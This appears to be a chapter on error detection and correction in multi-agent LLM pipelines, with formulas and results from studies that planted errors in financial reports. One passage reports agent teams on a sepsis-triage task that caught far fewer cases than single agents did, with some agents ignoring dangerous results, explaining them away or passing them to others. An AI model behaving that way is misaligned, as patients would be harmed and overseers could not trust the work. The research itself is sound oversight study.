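An error that later agents merely copy tends to persist, like the wrong name in Zeng's briefs. To stop it, a check has to notice the error and also replace it with something right. If a check notices a share d of the errors and corrects a share c of those it notices, then

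share of errors that pass = 1 − d × c

Averaged over many errors, this is the gain of the check.

Suppose the researcher agent in the bus pipeline gives a wrong price for a charging station in 100 runs. An early check compares the findings with the web pages they cite. It detects 80 of the errors and corrects 60 of them, so 40 pass. A late check reads the finished report, in which the price has become part of a total. On its own, it detects only 40 of the 100 errors and corrects 20 of them, so 80 pass. With both checks, 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of the errors pass, provided that the late check finds the errors the early one missed as often as it finds the others.

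If d and c were the same in both places, the late check would be better because it would remove as many of the researcher's errors as the early one and could also catch mistakes by the analyst and the writer. The case for checking early therefore depends on errors being easier to find or fix early on.

A check can also spoil correct work. Suppose 5% of handoffs are wrong and the check corrects 60% of those, which lowers the error rate by 3 points. If it also spoils 2% of the correct handoffs, it adds back 1.9 points. If it spoils 4% of them, it adds 3.8 points, and the overall error rate rises.

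In a long chain, checks can keep errors from accumulating. Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, model a chain in which each agent spoils its work with probability g, and a check removes a share r of the errors it inherits (r is d × c). The share of wrong handoffs then settles at

g ÷ (g + r − g × r)

In the earlier chain of ten agents that each failed 5% of the time, about 40% of runs failed. If a check at every handoff removes 60% of inherited errors, the failure rate levels off at about 8%, no matter how long the chain is. Even perfect checks would leave a failure rate of 5%, because the last agent can make a mistake after the last check. The model assumes that errors are independent, and Anand and Singh tested it only in simulations without real agents.

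### 346 planted errors in financial reports

Singh and Pawar tested checks in a pipeline that answers questions about companies' accounts. A researcher agent extracts figures from official filings, an analyst agent calculates changes and ratios, and a writer agent writes up the results in a few hundred words. A reviewer agent then looks for inconsistencies but cannot see the filings. After the first stage, a program planted 346 errors across 140 questions, changing dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

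The first test measured how easy the errors were to find at each stage, using two detectors. GPT-4o, by now an old model, judged the text without any reference, and a program compared the figures with the correct ones.

| Text examined | GPT-4o | Program with correct figures | At least one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's findings | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
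| Writer's prose | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewed report | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Singh and Pawar illustrate the decline with a wrong figure for Boeing's costs, $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst uses it to calculate a rise of 8.3%, the writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves the text because it is consistent. A reader would then have to trace the explanation back through the calculation to the original figure to find the error.

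Part of the decline may have a more harmless cause, since a detector cannot flag a wrong figure that is no longer there. In a later experiment without checks, only 60.7% of the wrong figures were still in the final report, because agents had dropped or replaced the rest. That experiment used a different model, so it isn't certain how many figures had disappeared in the first one.

Stronger models found more of the errors in the researcher's findings, with detection ranging from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. Wrong dollar amounts were generally harder to spot than wrong percentages, because a large company's costs could plausibly be 15% higher than they are. To recognise such an error, a model needs the right figure, or at least a related one, as well as good judgement.

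### Survival with and without checks

In the main experiment, Singh and Pawar ran the pipeline without checks, with one check after the last agent, and with a check at each of the three handoffs. All the checks were programs that compared figures with reference values. The checks at the handoffs also gave the next agent the correct figure.

| | No check | Final check | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
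| Wrong figures still in the report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Right figures restored | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Reports without a planted error | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Consistency score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. But their final check could only flag errors, because no agent came after it to correct them. In the formula, c was zero, so every error would have passed even if the check had detected them all. The difference between 60.7% and 58.4% must be chance variation between runs. The experiment shows that checks that can correct errors work better than one that can't, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from checking early.

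In a fairer comparison, the final check could return the report to the writer. This check might do quite well, since the program with the correct figures still flagged 67.1% of the errors in the first experiment's reviewed reports.

The checks also had reference values, which few real pipelines have. A check in a real pipeline would first have to find the right figure in the filing, and it might pick the wrong year or the wrong line of a table.

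The lower consistency score with checks between stages is hard to interpret. Singh and Pawar report that it was 0.51 points below the score with only a final check. But the final check changed nothing, and the pipeline with it still scored 0.28 points higher than the one without checks, so much of the difference could be noise. The score also doesn't measure whether the figures are true.

### Three checks with the same blind spots

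The first handoff check flagged 75.4% of the errors, the second 51.7% and the third 10.7%. Singh and Pawar multiply the shares that each one missed to predict how many errors survive:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%

The measured figure was 16.2%. The paper attributes the gap to figures that agents had rewritten in another format, but the multiplication is the more likely problem. It is valid only if the checks are independent, meaning that the second is equally likely to catch an error whether or not the first missed it. Independent checks with these detection rates would together have flagged 89% of the errors. The actual checks flagged 76.9%, only 1.5 points more than the first check alone, so nearly all the errors the later checks flagged were ones the first had already found. The checks used the same method and tended to miss the same errors.

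The later checks may still have been useful, although Singh and Pawar advise developers to spend on the first check before any other. After the first warning, 70% of the wrong figures still appeared in the analyst's output, compared with 92% without checks. After the second check, 25% appeared in the writer's output, compared with 66% without checks. A second warning about the same figure may have helped, but the experiment did not include a run with only the first check, which is needed to settle this.

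In 87 of the 266 flagged cases, the warning removed the wrong figure but the next agent failed to use the correction, which left a gap in the report.

### Noticing an error without correcting it

Correction is harder when nobody supplies the right answer. Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, studied agents that debated maths and science questions or reviewed their own answers. They counted an error as detected whenever an agent changed its answer, then checked whether the new answer was right.

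When agents changed an answer, most of the new answers were wrong in all 14 combinations of model, test and method analysed. The share of wrong answers ranged from 53% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on graduate-level science questions to 94% for the very small Llama 3.2 1B on school maths. How often agents changed an answer varied much more, from about 1% to 21% of the time.

A low correction rate limits the benefit of detecting more errors. A check that detects half of all errors but corrects only a fifth of those lets 90% pass. If it detected every error, 80% would still pass.

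However, when answers are scored only as right or wrong, replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower accuracy. Changes raise accuracy if agents turn more wrong answers into right ones than the other way round. This can happen even when most changes produce wrong answers, contrary to Nilayam and colleagues' argument that more agents or rounds cannot raise expected accuracy in that case. When GPT-4.1 debated competition maths, 84% of its changed answers were wrong, yet accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%, though some of that gain probably came from taking a majority vote among the agents.

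Nilayam and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of changes altered a right answer. That is hard to reconcile with their result for Llama 3.2 1B, whose accuracy fell by 10 points when it reviewed its own work. A drop that large implies that the model changed many right answers to wrong ones.

### Repair and harm by role

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, counted how often a stage corrected a wrong answer from the stage before (a repair) and how often it replaced a right answer with a wrong one (a harm). A planner agent proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor read that answer and then worked out its own, and a critic could revise the result. All three saw the question.

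| Model | Role | Repair rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Executor | 1.27% | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Critic | 2.66% | 0.25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Executor | 10.01% | 0.25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Critic | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4o | Executor | 2.28% | 1.33% |
| GPT-4o | Critic | 5.20% | 0.89% |

Every model repaired more than it harmed in both roles, although Claude as a critic spoiled nearly two answers for every three it repaired.

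The rates seem to be percentages of all cases, including those where the previous answer was already right. Barrak describes them as combined rates for three sets of questions, but they correspond to whole numbers of cases for only one of the three, a set of exam questions called AGIEval. For example, 10.01% is 79 out of 789.

This kind of repair rate depends on how many errors an agent receives. Claude as an executor sometimes followed GPT-4o, whose plans were wrong in 40% of the AGIEval cases, while Gemini followed only Claude or itself. If all planners made errors at their average rates, Claude corrected about half of the wrong answers it received, Gemini about a seventh and GPT-4o about a twelfth. Receiving more errors therefore explains at most part of Claude's lead. Gemini's rate may be low partly because it was usually checking its own model's answers, and a model that gets a question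 wrong once is likely to get it wrong again.

Three copies of Gemini in a row answered 93.5% of the AGIEval questions correctly, compared with 92.4% for a single copy. The same arrangement raised GPT-4o from 43.7% to 77.2%. Checks helped the weaker model more because it left more errors to correct, but a single copy of Gemini still scored higher than three copies of GPT-4o.

### Responsibility for the whole

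Adding reviewers does not guarantee that anyone looks for the error that matters. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The manager divided the work, and each programmer wrote a part. The team is a hub with eight spokes rather than a chain, but it has the same weakness, which is that each agent sees mainly its own share.

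In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They were asked to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but the data made it impossible to do both. Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and at most 5 points with two less capable models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap.

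Srinivasan and colleagues tried reviews by dedicated reviewers, by fellow programmers and by the manager. None reliably closed the gap, even when they told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to change any file, worked better. Averaged over the models, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 points. Having the manager write down the safety requirements first raised it by 15 points, and doing both raised it by 32.

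Judging by the records of the sepsis task, this seems to be because agents in teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, so they discovered fewer dangerous results, and were less likely to fix those they did discover. Some ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent, which Srinivasan and colleagues call diffusion of responsibility. These differences statistically account for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. In the formula, a responsible agent with access to every file can raise both d and c, whereas a reviewer of one part may never see the failure.

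In the news task, the same behaviour accounted for only 16% of the gap, and naming a responsible agent hardly helped unless the team also had written requirements. The experimenters observed the behaviour but did not control it, so even the 84% figure doesn't prove that less checking caused the gap.

### Corrections that arrive late

A slow check can cause overcorrection, as happens when a beer game player ignores orders in transit. *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) models agents that keep revising an estimate while a checker reports how far off it was some rounds earlier.

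Suppose an estimate is 8 too high and each correction removes half of the reported error. With up-to-date reports, the error falls to 4, then 2, then 1. If the reports are five rounds old, the checker reports an error of 8 for six rounds, and the agents subtract 4 each time. The estimate is then 16 too low, twice as far off as at the start.

Itkin had six language models follow this rule on questions with numerical answers. When reports were five rounds old, 58% to 100% of each model's runs overshot the true value, compared with at most 4% when reports were up to date. Itkin told the models to follow the suggested corrections, so this shows what the rule does when agents obey it. In a separate study with 400 factual questions and an ordinary checker, Itkin could not establish that delay made answers less stable. Delay is most dangerous when agents keep working during the check and the correction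 is a quantity to add or subtract. If the checker instead supplies the right price, delay doesn't cause an overshoot, because applying the same price twice changes nothing.

### Where a check pays

Singh and Pawar's advice to check early fits their experiment, in which every error entered after the first stage. Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Sherlock*, planted faults at every position in more than 100 workflows. Faults in the last stage did the most damage to the final answer, followed by faults in the first. Faults in the middle did the least because later agents often corrected them. Stages that combined several inputs were also more vulnerable. Their system therefore gives priority to checking the last stage, then the first, and uses any remaining budget to check stages with many inputs.

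These checks can revise the output, unlike the final check in the financial pipeline. When a check in the middle of a workflow changes something important, the system also repeats the later steps that depended on it. Later agents keep working while the check runs, which cut running time by up to 48.7% compared with waiting.

Some checks are expensive. Ro and colleagues found that using language models to check a single output could multiply its cost by up to 53 and the time it took by up to 29, and that the more expensive methods were not always more accurate. Anand and Singh's model gives a rule for when a check is worth its price:

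highest price worth paying = cost of a wrong output × share of inputs that are wrong × r × (1 − g)

The check is worth up to $5.70 ($100 × 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.95) if a wrong analysis costs the council $100, 10% of the findings are wrong, the check removes 60% of those errors, and the analyst makes errors of its own in 5% of its work. A program that compares figures costs far less, but an hour of an expert's time costs more, so the council should probably save expert review for conclusions that would be expensive to get wrong.

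A check is usually most worthwhile when it has something independent to compare with. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that letting debating agents retrieve evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%, while increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. Likewise, the inspector that Bu and colleagues added to their maths pipeline was most useful when it could see the original problem.

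When nobody knows the right answer, a check can compare the output with a written rule. The spending cap in the beer game blocked excessive orders without requiring anyone to know the best order. In a text pipeline, a program can reject findings that give a price without a source, or a total that does not equal the price times the number of stations. But *Maat* (2026), which describes a system of such rules, points out that they catch only the errors that break them. An invented price with a link to a real web page would satisfy both rules.

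For the bus pipeline, this suggests checking the researcher's prices against the cited pages before the analyst uses them, while each is still a single figure that a program or another agent can look up. A second check should compare the finished report with the council's question and the analyst's figures, and the checker needs the authority to change the report or send it back. Asking another copy of the same model whether the report looks right would probably help much less, because it might well find the same invented price plausible.
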